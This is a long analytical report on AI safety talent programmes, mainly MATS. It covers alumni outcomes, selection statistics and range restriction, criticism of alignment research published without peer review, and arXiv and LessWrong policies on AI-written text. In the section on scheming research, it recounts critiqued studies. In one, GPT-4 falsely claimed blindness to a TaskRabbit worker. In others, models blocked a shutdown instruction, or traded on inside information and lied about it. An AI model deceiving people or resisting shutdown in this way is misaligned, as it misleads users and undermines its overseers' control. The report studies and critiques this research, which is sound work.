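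According to the evaluation, which had no control group, the camp attracts people who are already interested, and some of them might have become researchers anyway. If half of the new researchers would have done so without the camp, the cost per additional researcher doubles to $24,000 to $60,000.

Arb's directors had attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. Even so, when Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, the camp was the only one that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. It was also one of the least well funded. MATS suggested in a reply that the camp paid for an evaluation because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to.

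### Where MATS fellows went

MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working in alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Only one respondent was working on making AI more capable.

Most of them were outsiders by the usual standard for credentials. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40%, a master's for 40% and a doctorate for 20%. MATS did not report careers by degree, but if 78% were working in alignment and 80% had no doctorate, at least 58% of respondents were doing alignment work without one. Some of them were doctoral students, so they may not have stayed outsiders for long.

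The alumni who didn't answer the survey matter more. Of the roughly 157 people who had been through the four programmes, 36% were working in alignment if none of the non-respondents were, and 90% if all of them were. Respondents also described their own work, and "independently" could cover both a productive researcher with a grant and someone reading papers between job applications. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had found short grants too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said people they had met through MATS made it bearable.

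Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research during or since the programme, but the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, which doesn't have to pass peer review.

Newer figures come from MATS (2026), a website with 31 analyses of how the programme chose its fellows and what they did afterwards. MATS staff almost certainly produced the analyses, although the website names no author and is separate from MATS's main site. The analyses use private application records, and *10.0 process & design questions* mentions that someone called Sanyu spotted a fault in the application form. MATS's staff page lists a Sanyu who runs the application process. The written summaries sometimes contradict the tables. The tables are closer to the data and usually more reliable, but some also contain mistakes.

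MATS received 123 replies to a survey of its alumni in late 2025, and the table in its online report covers 106 of them. Averaged over all cohorts, the table puts 95% of these people at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab. The accompanying text says that 50% to 80% or more work at AI safety organisations. Some lab employees could count in both groups, but 81% at frontier labs is hard to believe, and the table's labels are probably wrong. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

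In the same survey, 32 alumni said MATS had given them better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. The fellowship therefore also provides a credential to people who may not have traditional ones.

MATS also tracks publications, which don't depend on who answers a survey. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 146 of the 199 fellows tracked (73%) had at least one publication. These fellows last took part in a programme or its extension between winter 2023–24 and winter 2024–25. The share was 84% for fellows who stayed for an extension of several months and 62% for the rest. MATS chooses who gets an extension, so the gap reflects both extra time and better prospects at the start.

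The largest set of alumni records is Chris Clay's collection of 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. About 80% were still working in AI safety, which is similar to the rate for MATS alone. Clay thinks a third to a half of all alumni mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, so this sample also misses many people, and those who have left the field have less reason to list a fellowship in it. He also decided fairly quickly, partly with AI tools, whose current job counted as AI safety.

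Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before, 72 had done one afterwards, and some had done both. A second fellowship can be as sensible as a second internship. But if someone does two fellowships and then gets a job, both programmes can report a success, so adding up the programmes' figures overstates how many people they brought into the field. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 20% of alumni went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% at MATS.

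### How many would have got there anyway

Talent programmes in AI safety have received at least $70 million. None of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters audited had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses and has raised $35 million, reports that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term or saying how many people it counted.

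When programmes consider the counterfactual at all, they ask participants to guess what would have happened without the programme. In the 2024 survey, 78% of MATS alumni answered that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Another 10% thought that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months. The 78% figure is hard to interpret because someone who answers "possibly" may think the chance was small.

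Thirty per cent of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this keen would have found a way into alignment anyway, in which case alumni outcomes partly reflect how well MATS selects people. She may be right, but some alumni might have been willing to work unpaid because they had no other way into the field.

Employers might also have filled the same jobs with equally good people, especially at junior level. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the evidence on hiring in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. She thinks the field is short of senior mentors, grantmakers and people who can run organisations. Finding out whether a job would have gone to someone equally good means asking employers, and Thomas-Walters found that only 80,000 Hours had come close to doing this.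 It counted 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, responded to the audit by saying that the programme mainly tries to get strong people into the field faster, and he pointed to organisations that alumni have founded. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, says that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. If so, Apollo alone could be worth more than dozens of junior placements, which a placement rate would not show.

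Funders have more information than they publish. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's talent-recruitment team, argues that past programmes had large and predictable effects, citing the team's surveys and many conversations. Kidd's organisation says Coefficient Giving has also done detailed evaluations of MATS. These may be good, but they are private, so other donors can't check them.

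As a cheap improvement, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who just got in with people who just missed out, as economists did with NIH grants. Programmes already have the application scores, and anyone can look up who is working in AI safety 18 months later. MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026 and put 63 people on its waiting list, who are an obvious comparison group. If 80% of the fellows and 60% of the waiting list were working in the field after 18 months, the gap of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 14 points. A single cohort would therefore be enough to detect a large effect, but several programmes would have to pool their data to detect a modest one.

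Such a study would measure the effect on the last few people admitted. If most of a programme's benefit comes from two or three outstanding fellows, who would never be near the cut-off, the study would miss it.

### Choosing 126 people from 2,203

The same records help answer whether credentials are a good way to pick people. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. A first screen removed about 10% of them, and a language model then graded the remaining applications. For applicants who wanted to do experiments, research skills counted for 50% of the grade, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%. This grading left 804 people, and mentors ranked 189 of them as people they would accept. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of applicants.

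Applicants with no college education are rare, as the table from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows.

| Programme | Applications | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% |
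| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% |

The written summary describes a slow shift towards people with fewer formal credentials, but the table shows the opposite over the first four cohorts. The share with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%, and the doctoral share rose from 20% to 28%. The summer 2026 row appears to support the summary until one adds up its percentages, which come to only 75%. If the missing quarter all had doctorates, the true doctoral share would be 33% instead of 8%. So we can't tell what happened in 2026. (The total of 2,210 applications includes seven duplicates.)

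Alignment fellowships therefore provide fairly good evidence about people without doctorates, but poor evidence about people without any degree. About 26 of the winter 2026 applicants, or two per cent, had no degree, and perhaps one or two of them got in.

### What predicted mentors' ratings

During the programme, mentors rate fellows on skill in their area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined these ratings into one score and tried to predict it from application data, including level of education, a coding test and, in the last two cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as publication record and research independence.

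These features explained 8% of the variation in ratings in the winter 2024–25 cohort, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% in winter 2026. The written summary gives the figure as less than 25%, which is true only of the first cohort. No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, so a fellow's degree was at best a weak guide to how mentors rated them.

Even the two higher figures are probably inflated. The winter 2026 analysis used at least seven features to predict the ratings of 55 fellows. With so few people, seven meaningless features would explain about 13% of the variation in ratings by chance (7 ÷ 54).

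Some of the unexplained variation comes from the ratings. The four scores mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that mentors form one overall impression of a fellow and score everything to match. Mentors also rate generously. In an earlier cohort, according to MATS, they gave the average fellow 8.1 out of 10 for whether the fellow should get support to continue. If nearly everyone gets a high mark, there is little difference between fellows for an application to predict. Two fellows with equal ability may also get very different ratings because one had a better project or a more attentive mentor.

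Past work predicted later publications somewhat better than degrees did. In the two most recent cohorts, the reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record contributed more to the predictions than any other feature. This fits Sempere's finding that grantees with relevant experience did better. It is also unsurprising, since people who have published before tend to publish again. MATS tested the predictions on the same small groups of fellows it had used to make them, so they look more accurate than they are.

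### Range restriction

Mentors rated only the people who had been admitted, so their ratings are not enough to conclude that funders should ignore degrees. Among people who have already passed a selection, the relationship between what helped them pass and how they later perform is usually weaker than it is among all applicants. Statisticians call this range restriction. Height, for example, is a great advantage in basketball, but it predicts success much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

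The size of the effect can be large. Suppose a test has a correlation of *r* with later performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the people with the highest scores. If *u* is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants, the correlation among those admitted is:

*r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

For a programme that takes the top 5.7% of a bell curve, *u* is about 0.38, so a correlation of 0.5 among applicants falls to about 0.21 among fellows. The test is just as good, but it explains 25% of the variation among applicants and less than 5% among fellows. With 70 fellows, a correlation of 0.21 could easily look like zero by chance.

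Among everyone who applied to MATS to do experimental research, the language model scored applicants whom a mentor later ranked above those no mentor ranked in 82% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that the figure was only 68% among those who had already passed the screen. Much of the score's apparent accuracy came from the screen itself, since mentors ranked relatively few people who had failed it. Among 87 applicants who took a further test that Anthropic had designed, the score had almost no relationship with their results.

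The coding test is harder to interpret. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that the test predicted who got in, at 70% to 78% on the same measure, but its correlation with mentors' ratings of those admitted was between −0.18 and 0.02. MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight, which is reasonable if the aim is to rank strong applicants. But the data can't show whether the test helps to reject weak ones, because mentors didn't rate the people who failed.

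Limited evidence suggests that the test finds people whom other measures miss. In summer 2026, mentors ranked five of the 14 applicants whom MATS had advanced because of their coding scores, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the usual way.

For the same reason, MATS's ratings suggest only that a doctorate adds little information about someone who has already impressed a good selection panel. A doctorate may still be useful to a grantmaker sorting through 1,000 unread applications.

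### Why academic referees went with lower ratings

One finding appears to count against academic credentials. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from the winter 2026 cohort. The 40 who had listed an AI or machine learning academic as a referee averaged 7.18 in their mentors' ratings, and the other 46 averaged 7.67. Fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged slightly higher than those without one, at 7.65 compared with 7.31.

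This is weak evidence about degrees, because having an academic referee doesn't show whether someone has a doctorate. The finding comes from one small cohort, without a margin of error, and MATS compared seven types of referee, so one gap of half a point could be luck. The nine fellows with referees from other sciences had the highest average (7.90), which doesn't suggest a general problem with academics. Mentors also rated knowledge of AI safety and commitment to it, and people from ordinary machine learning departments may have had less time to learn the subject.

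Selection could also produce the gap by itself. Suppose a programme scores each applicant's references and their own projects out of ten each, and requires a total of at least 12. An applicant with eight points for references needs only four for projects, while one with two for references needs all ten. Even if the two scores are unrelated among applicants, the fellows with the best references will on average have the weakest projects. If mentors judge fellows by their projects, good references will then appear to predict worse performance.

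MATS's selectors seem to favour applicants with academic referees. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 11.3% of applicants who had an academic referee in AI or machine learning, compared with 7.1% of those who didn't, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. The gap was wider for referees from AI safety organisations, at 19.6% against 7.2%. This puts outsiders at a disadvantage, because people who have never worked in the field have trouble getting a reference from someone in it. Mentors may still be right to consider such references, since the referee has probably seen the applicant do similar work.

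### What a good screen misses

A selection process can be much better than chance and still reject most of the people it is looking for. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a funder and 50 of them would do strong work. The funder can support 100 people. Picking at random would find five of the 50. A good screen finds 20:

| | Would do strong work | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 20 | 80 | 100 |
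| Rejected | 30 | 870 | 900 |

The screen is four times as good as chance, but it misses 30 of the 50 people who would do strong work. Four in five of the people it selects don't do strong work, so a funder looking back at its grants could wrongly conclude that the screen is useless.

In this invented example, a weak predictor is still worth using as a screen, because 20% of the chosen applicants succeed, compared with 5% of all applicants. But a rejection is only weak evidence of low ability. A rejected applicant's chance of doing strong work is 30 in 900, or 3.3%, which is only slightly below the 5% for all applicants.

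Requiring every grantee to have a doctorate would be a far worse screen. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 applicants have doctorates, which is close to the share at MATS before 2026, and that they are twice as likely as the others to do strong work. Then 8% of them (20 people) would do strong work, as would 4% of the other 750 (30 people). The rule would also keep 20 strong applicants and exclude 30, but it would leave the funder with 250 people to choose from instead of 100. Most of the strong applicants would not have a doctorate, even if doctorates were a very useful sign, because most applicants don't have one.

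In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Lawrence Chan, who has worked at Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, recalls that a workshop organiser told him in 2015 that he was probably not good enough at maths to contribute to AI safety. OpenAI also twice rejected him for internships without an interview. Chan thinks that education, grades and number of publications are relatively weak signs of research ability. He says that Berkeley's AI doctoral programme expects first-round reviewers to spend only about ten minutes on each application, which is too little to judge someone's ability accurately. His colleague Beth Barnes thinks she probably scored below the usual cut-off on the coding test for a training course that she attended anyway, and she later ran the Center's work on evaluating models. Both examples are of people who went on to succeed, so they can't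 show how often a rejection is a mistake.

Chan also collected one senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior researchers. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point out of ten. The two people who eventually did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". These ratings are only one person's judgement, but they suggest that early impressions are a particularly poor guide to who the very best people will be.

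MATS has some direct evidence about people its screen would have missed. Neel Nanda runs his own selection process alongside the main one. In summer 2026, fourteen of the people he had trained failed the general screen, but mentors still ranked eight of them, mostly through Nanda's process. He had seen them do research, which is much more informative than an application form. MATS also let through 118 other people with lower scores, and mentors ranked 11% of them (about 13 people), compared with 24% of everyone who reached the final stage. The lower scores were justified, but the screen would have excluded some people whom mentors wanted.

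Letting people reapply may be the cheapest way to find some of the others. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 15% of returning applicants and 6% of first-time applicants. The gap was much smaller among those who reached the final stage, so returning applicants mainly did better in the early screens. They may have improved, or weaker applicants may not have reapplied. A funder could encourage the right people to return by telling applicants how close they came, and could pay those who came closest for a few weeks' work before deciding again.

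## Criticism of research done outside peer review

Publication counts for MATS alumni include LessWrong posts, so they don't show whether anyone checked the work. In peer review, an editor asks two or three specialists to read a paper and recommend whether to publish it. Several critics think alignment has suffered because so much of its research doesn't go through this step. Many of their examples come from labs and universities, so their criticism isn't limited to people without credentials.

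### How alignment research gets checked

LessWrong's moderators read the first submission from every new user, and *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that they post rejected submissions on a separate page with their reasons. Readers vote and comment on the posts that are accepted. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective sister site, someone needs "significant trust" from existing members, and Transformer reports that having a job in alignment is not enough. The suggested route is to post a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. This route is fairly open to people without degrees, provided the right readers notice them.

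Researchers also post preprints (papers that have not yet gone through peer review) on the arXiv server. Its volunteer moderators check that a paper is scientific and fits the subject area, but not that it is correct. Funders mostly read proposals, and the mentors who usually know a newcomer's work best may be its co-authors.

The main advantage of peer review over posting on a forum is that someone has agreed to read the whole paper. *An Alignment Journal* (2026), written by the founders of a new journal for the field, criticizes feedback on informal research as "extremely uneven and illegible", with only the most popular work getting deep expert review. Unknown authors are the least likely to get such review.

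David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons alignment researchers outside academia give him for not submitting to conferences. They say everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy. The first reason is close to the critics' complaint. A funder could fix the second problem by paying for an experienced co-author or editor.

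### A field that trains, funds and judges its own members

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine how people in AI safety form and spread their beliefs. They argue that the overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied the community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and they argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might hear about AI risk at a campus group, get career advice from a charity in the same movement, and then post research on the movement's forum. The people who judge the student's work at each stage probably accept the same basic arguments.

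Alignment researchers train and judge their own members, which could let a mistaken belief survive but doesn't show that any particular belief is mistaken. Established disciplines do this too, but alignment is more exposed to the problem because so much of its money comes from a few like-minded donors. In 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund made grants across the field and then closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

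Ahmed and colleagues published in a special journal issue whose editors were also suspicious of mainstream computer science. According to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* in Tech Policy Press, the editors thought a few industrialists limit what people can say in the field's publications. Anyone who agrees with them would be unlikely to expect computer science conferences to fix alignment's problems.

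A LessWrong post sharing the study's abstract and introduction got three comments. One reader found the text hard to read and couldn't identify the main point, the person who had posted it explained that they weren't an author, and another reader suggested better formatting. Nobody discussed whether the argument was right. This is only one thread, but it shows that posting research on a public forum doesn't guarantee debate about it.

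Transformer makes a similar complaint about insularity, based mainly on interviews. It argues that a few ideas can come to dominate because researchers and funders live and work in a few places, and many are friends or partners. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The magazine discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. This could make it too gentle with Coefficient Giving, but gives it no obvious motive to exaggerate the insularity of a field that Coefficient Giving also supports.

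Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a small team, told Transformer that choosing people he already knew was much easier than vetting strangers. The field's defenders can also point out that academics ignored alignment for years, so early researchers had few outsiders to consult. These points help explain how the field became insular, but they don't answer the criticism, because a group that formed for good reasons can still share a mistake.

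### Old methods under new names

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) make the more specific criticism that when Olah's group and others brought mechanistic interpretability to language models in 2021, other researchers in the field already had much the same goals and methods. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were already publishing analyses of what happens inside language models in 2016, and they had a popular workshop by 2018 and a track at their main conference by 2020. Mechanistic interpretability had developed separately, from Olah's work on image models. He chose the name to distinguish his approach, which was new in computer vision, from methods that highlight the most important pixels in a picture.

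Until mid-2023, the newer group mostly shared its work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in alignment argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know the newer group existed. Meanwhile, the reading lists in popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability started with work from 2021 or 2022.

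One example is activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and sees whether the answer changes. Nanda's guide to the field credited the method to a 2022 paper, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Failing to cite earlier work is unfair to the researchers who did it, but forgetting their mistakes can do more damage. By 2019, NLP researchers, who had long used probes to read information from a model's activations, had found that a badly designed test could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. They had started using stricter controls. Alignment researchers met a similar problem in 2026, when partly random sparse autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones. People who knew the older work might have run that check sooner.

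Much of Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence for the clash between the two groups consists of social media posts in which NLP researchers complained that others were "reinventing" their work. These complaints weren't only about amateurs. Yonatan Belinkov, a professor at the Technion in Israel, criticised one paper for ignoring about five years of research. Its authors included Andy Zou, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, and Hendrycks, who has a doctorate in computer science. The problem was that they came from a different research community, so a rule requiring doctorates would not have helped.

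Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular and bringing in money. They see the two groups converging, with NLP researchers increasingly adopting the word "mechanistic", although *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says academics have not widely adopted it.

Anyone can search for earlier work without submitting a paper, so the common defence that conferences are slow doesn't answer this criticism. A better defence, and sometimes a true one, is that the new version of a method does something the old one couldn't. Alex Turner's steering vectors, for example, were simpler to find than earlier ones.

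### AI scheming and ape language

The UK AI Security Institute funds alignment research, but some of its own staff have criticised research on one of the field's most prominent topics, scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare experiments on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes.

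Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers were impressed, but nobody had calculated how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, later recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs asking for an orange. Funding for this research collapsed after he published.

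Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as if they had human intentions. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

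In another experiment, researchers told models to solve a series of maths problems and then told them to shut down partway through. The models sometimes blocked the shutdown. They might just have been confused by the conflicting instructions, though the behaviour looks like self-preservation. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If models wavered just as often, the shutdown result would be much less alarming.

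Some researchers reply that they only meant to show that a behaviour is possible. One team got a model to trade on inside information and then lie about it. They called the result an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how often this would happen. That is a good answer to the complaint that they didn't measure a rate, because one clear case can prove that a behaviour is possible, but it doesn't answer the complaint about missing controls. Without controls, we don't know whether the model was scheming or following the prompt.

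Summerfield and colleagues found no sign that any of the main studies they cited had been peer reviewed. But peer review hadn't prevented the mistakes about apes. *Science* published the first report on Washoe in 1969, ten years before it published Terrace's results. The comparison is therefore a better argument for control conditions and complete records than for journals. Many teams that study scheming already release their code and transcripts, so a sceptic can repeat the experiment. *Lessons from a Chimp* is itself a preprint, and it covers no experiments after July 2025.

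### Would peer review have helped?

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure how much independent checking alignment research receives. None of the ten alignment papers in his pilot study cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. With so few papers, the true share citing an outside check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also judged all the papers himself and had no comparison group from ordinary machine learning. The test also puts new work at a disadvantage, because a paper can seldom cite a replication of a result it is announcing for the first time.

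Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, defends publishing without peer review by arguing that review is too slow. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, and he told Transformer that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Speed is a good reason to publish before review, but not to skip it. Many machine learning researchers post a preprint first and submit it to a conference afterwards.

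Peer review also misses a lot. Overworked reviewers in machine learning increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviews, a practice that ICML, a major conference, has condemned. The Next Web describes an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026, including papers that had passed peer review. These figures show that peer review doesn't guarantee a sound paper, but they don't show that forum readers would catch more errors.

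Forum debate can be faster and more detailed than a conference review. Commenters on the logit lens post suggested measurements that corrected its author's first interpretation. But the timing is unpredictable. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress with forecasts behind it, attracted a lot of attention in April 2025. In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, dynomight recalls that almost all the early reaction was very general. A blogger called titotal published a detailed critique of the forecasting model only in June, after many people had already read the forecasts. dynomight estimated that forming a worthwhile technical opinion would take at least two weeks, which is a lot to expect from an unpaid reader.

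AI labs filter their research too. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than quality. In another account, a former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Bad filtering at OpenAI doesn't make a LessWrong post correct, but it matters to donors because independent researchers can publish results that would embarrass a lab.

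The founders of the new Alignment Journal are trying to combine the speed of forums with the guaranteed readers of peer review. They plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. A reviewer will also write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. *The Alignment Journal* (2026) lists senior editors including professors from MIT and Stanford, as well as Vanessa Kosoy, who won a round of the AI Alignment Prize. The journal began with invited papers, with plans to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

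The journal would help authors whose work gets little attention, but its money comes largely from AI safety donors, so it does less about the concentration that worries Ahmed and colleagues. Its editors also want theory and general principles. They normally reject a report of what someone found inside a model unless it makes a formal claim about what such findings can establish, which rules out a lot of experimental work by newcomers. Authors must usually post their paper on arXiv or another standard preprint server first, which has become harder for some.

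### When polished text is cheap

Until January 2026, someone posting on arXiv for the first time usually needed only an email address from a university or other research institution. Since 21 January, that address is no longer enough, and first-time authors need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Jones, 2026). arXiv can still waive this requirement for some people. In mathematics, an author may qualify automatically with both an institutional address and an earlier coauthored paper, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page.

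An endorser needs to have posted several papers in the area within the past five years. They should know the author or see the paper, and check that the author understands the basics of the subject, but they don't have to check that the result is correct.

Independent researchers generally needed an endorsement before January too, so the new rule changed little for them directly. But they now compete for endorsers' attention with students and other newcomers who used to qualify with a university email address. arXiv recommends asking someone you know personally and tells authors not to email large numbers of endorsers. Finding such a person is harder for someone who works alone than for a doctoral student with a supervisor. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes proposing a provisional route for people without endorsers and requesting a disability accommodation. arXiv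 replied that it "cannot make exceptions".

arXiv added a penalty in May 2026. An author can get a one-year ban if a paper contains clear evidence that nobody checked the output of a language model, such as invented references, leftover remarks from a chatbot, or a note to fill in the real numbers later. A section chair must confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal. After the year is over, a peer-reviewed journal or conference has to accept the author's papers before arXiv will take them. Careful authors have little to fear, but an independent researcher who makes this mistake could lose their main way of publishing.

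arXiv has good reason to act. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that it received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, about double its monthly number in 2020. Its computer science section also stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, according to techyes. That affects people who write conceptual arguments about alignment, which are often position papers.

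Text that takes little effort to produce hurts unknown authors even when their own work is good. Suppose a reader receives 100 papers from authors at known institutions, of which 60 are good, and 100 from unknown authors, of which 20 are good. The reader has time only for papers that look polished. At first, 90% of good papers and 10% of bad ones look polished. Then AI makes 90% of the bad papers look polished. Finally, unknown authors send three times as many bad papers because they are so easy to write.

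| Situation | Good papers among polished ones, known institutions | Good papers among polished ones, unknown authors |
|---|---|---|
| Polish takes work | 54 of 58 (93%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| AI makes polish cheap | 54 of 90 (60%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Unknown authors also send three times as many bad papers | 54 of 90 (60%) | 18 of 234 (8%) |

At the start, a polished paper by an unknown author is worth reading. By the end, a reader would have to go through about 13 such papers to find a good one, compared with fewer than two from known institutions. The same 18 good papers by unknown authors are still there, but it now makes sense for a busy reader to rely on affiliation or a friend's recommendation.

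These numbers are invented, but other systems already use an institutional address as a sign of trust. Many machine learning conferences take submissions through the website OpenReview. Algorithmic Learning Theory's *Submission instructions* warn that a new account without an institutional address can take up to two weeks to be approved, while one with such an address is approved automatically. Someone without an institutional address who opens an account a week before the deadline may miss it.

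AI can also help outsiders. In the comments on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, one user reported that a comment written with Claude's help had received 13 upvotes, while a comment they wrote alone in the same discussion had received 1. This kind of help benefits people who have good ideas but write badly or don't know the field's vocabulary, though the benefit shrinks as readers learn to distrust fluent writing by strangers.

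### How LessWrong handles AI-written posts

LessWrong's first policy on AI-assisted text, from 2025, let established users post it if they added significant value and vouched for everything in it. LessWrong suggested they spend at least one minute per 50 words. In a later note, it banned first-time writers from using any AI text.

LessWrong's moderators admitted in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) that they had enforced their earlier LLM policy "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". The new policy requires users to put text that an AI wrote or substantially edited in a labelled block. Software rejects a post by any user, new or existing, if its unlabelled text scores too high on an AI detector, and the moderators lowered the score needed for rejection. They warned that they would probably not approve a first post made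 up mostly of AI blocks.

Their main reason is that a post should tell readers what its author believes. If someone asks why the author is so confident about a claim, the answer shouldn't be that an AI wrote the sentence and the author isn't confident. This matters especially on a forum where readers do the checking, because they need an author who can answer their questions.

Neel Nanda objected that the rules seemed to require AI labels on several of his popular posts, including his DeepMind team's announcement that it was changing direction. He dictates a draft, has a model tidy it up, and edits the result. The moderators found that the detector scored his posts at zero and told him they were fine. They also offered to let people request an exemption before publishing. Nanda's posts passed the same test as everyone else's, but he could also explain his method to moderators who knew his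 work, which would be much harder for a new user.

New users get little time to make their case. One moderator has said that the site receives about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day, and that skimming and rejecting them takes 5 to 15 minutes, or roughly a minute each. Moderators could hardly read every post carefully, but at that speed they will probably reject some good ideas along with the bad writing. Publishing the rejected posts at least lets other people look for posts that were wrongly rejected.

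A reader of *An Alignment Journal*, the post announcing the new journal, proposed that authors put down a deposit, which would go to the reviewers if they rejected the paper as AI-generated junk. The same reader later suggested requiring the deposit only from independent researchers. This would discourage careless submissions, but it would also make researchers put up money because they lack an institution. One of the journal's founders cited *Quantum*, a physics journal that waives its fee for anyone who asks. As far as he knew, its editors had coped by rejecting bad papers before review. If that continues to work, a donor who pays for editors' time could help unknown authors more than a deposit would.

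## Independent grant, university post or lab job

Paying editors helps people who already have a paper to submit, but someone also has to fund the months of work behind it. A donor can give a researcher a personal grant, fund them through a university or nonprofit, or help them get a job at a lab, which would pay their salary.

### What each route provides

A grant to an independent researcher looks cheap because it usually pays only for their time. A university post or lab job also comes with colleagues, computers or access to models, which the grantee has to find separately.

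| | Independent grant | University | Nonprofit | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost to a donor | About $80,000 to $130,000 | From one student's stipend to several hundred thousand dollars for a project | Perhaps $100,000 to $300,000 per person | No salary to pay |
| Computing power | Whatever the grant covers | Often modest without a large grant | Depends on donors | By far the most |
| Unreleased models | Almost never | Rarely | A few evaluators, by agreement | Yes, for many staff |
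| Mentoring | The researcher has to find it | A supervisor, who may not know alignment | Senior colleagues, where there are enough | Strong, especially for experiments |
| Freedom to publish | Almost complete | Almost complete | Mostly free, except for confidential information | The company decides |
| Job security | Months, or a year or two | High with tenure, otherwise fixed-term | Depends on a few donors | High pay, but plans can change |

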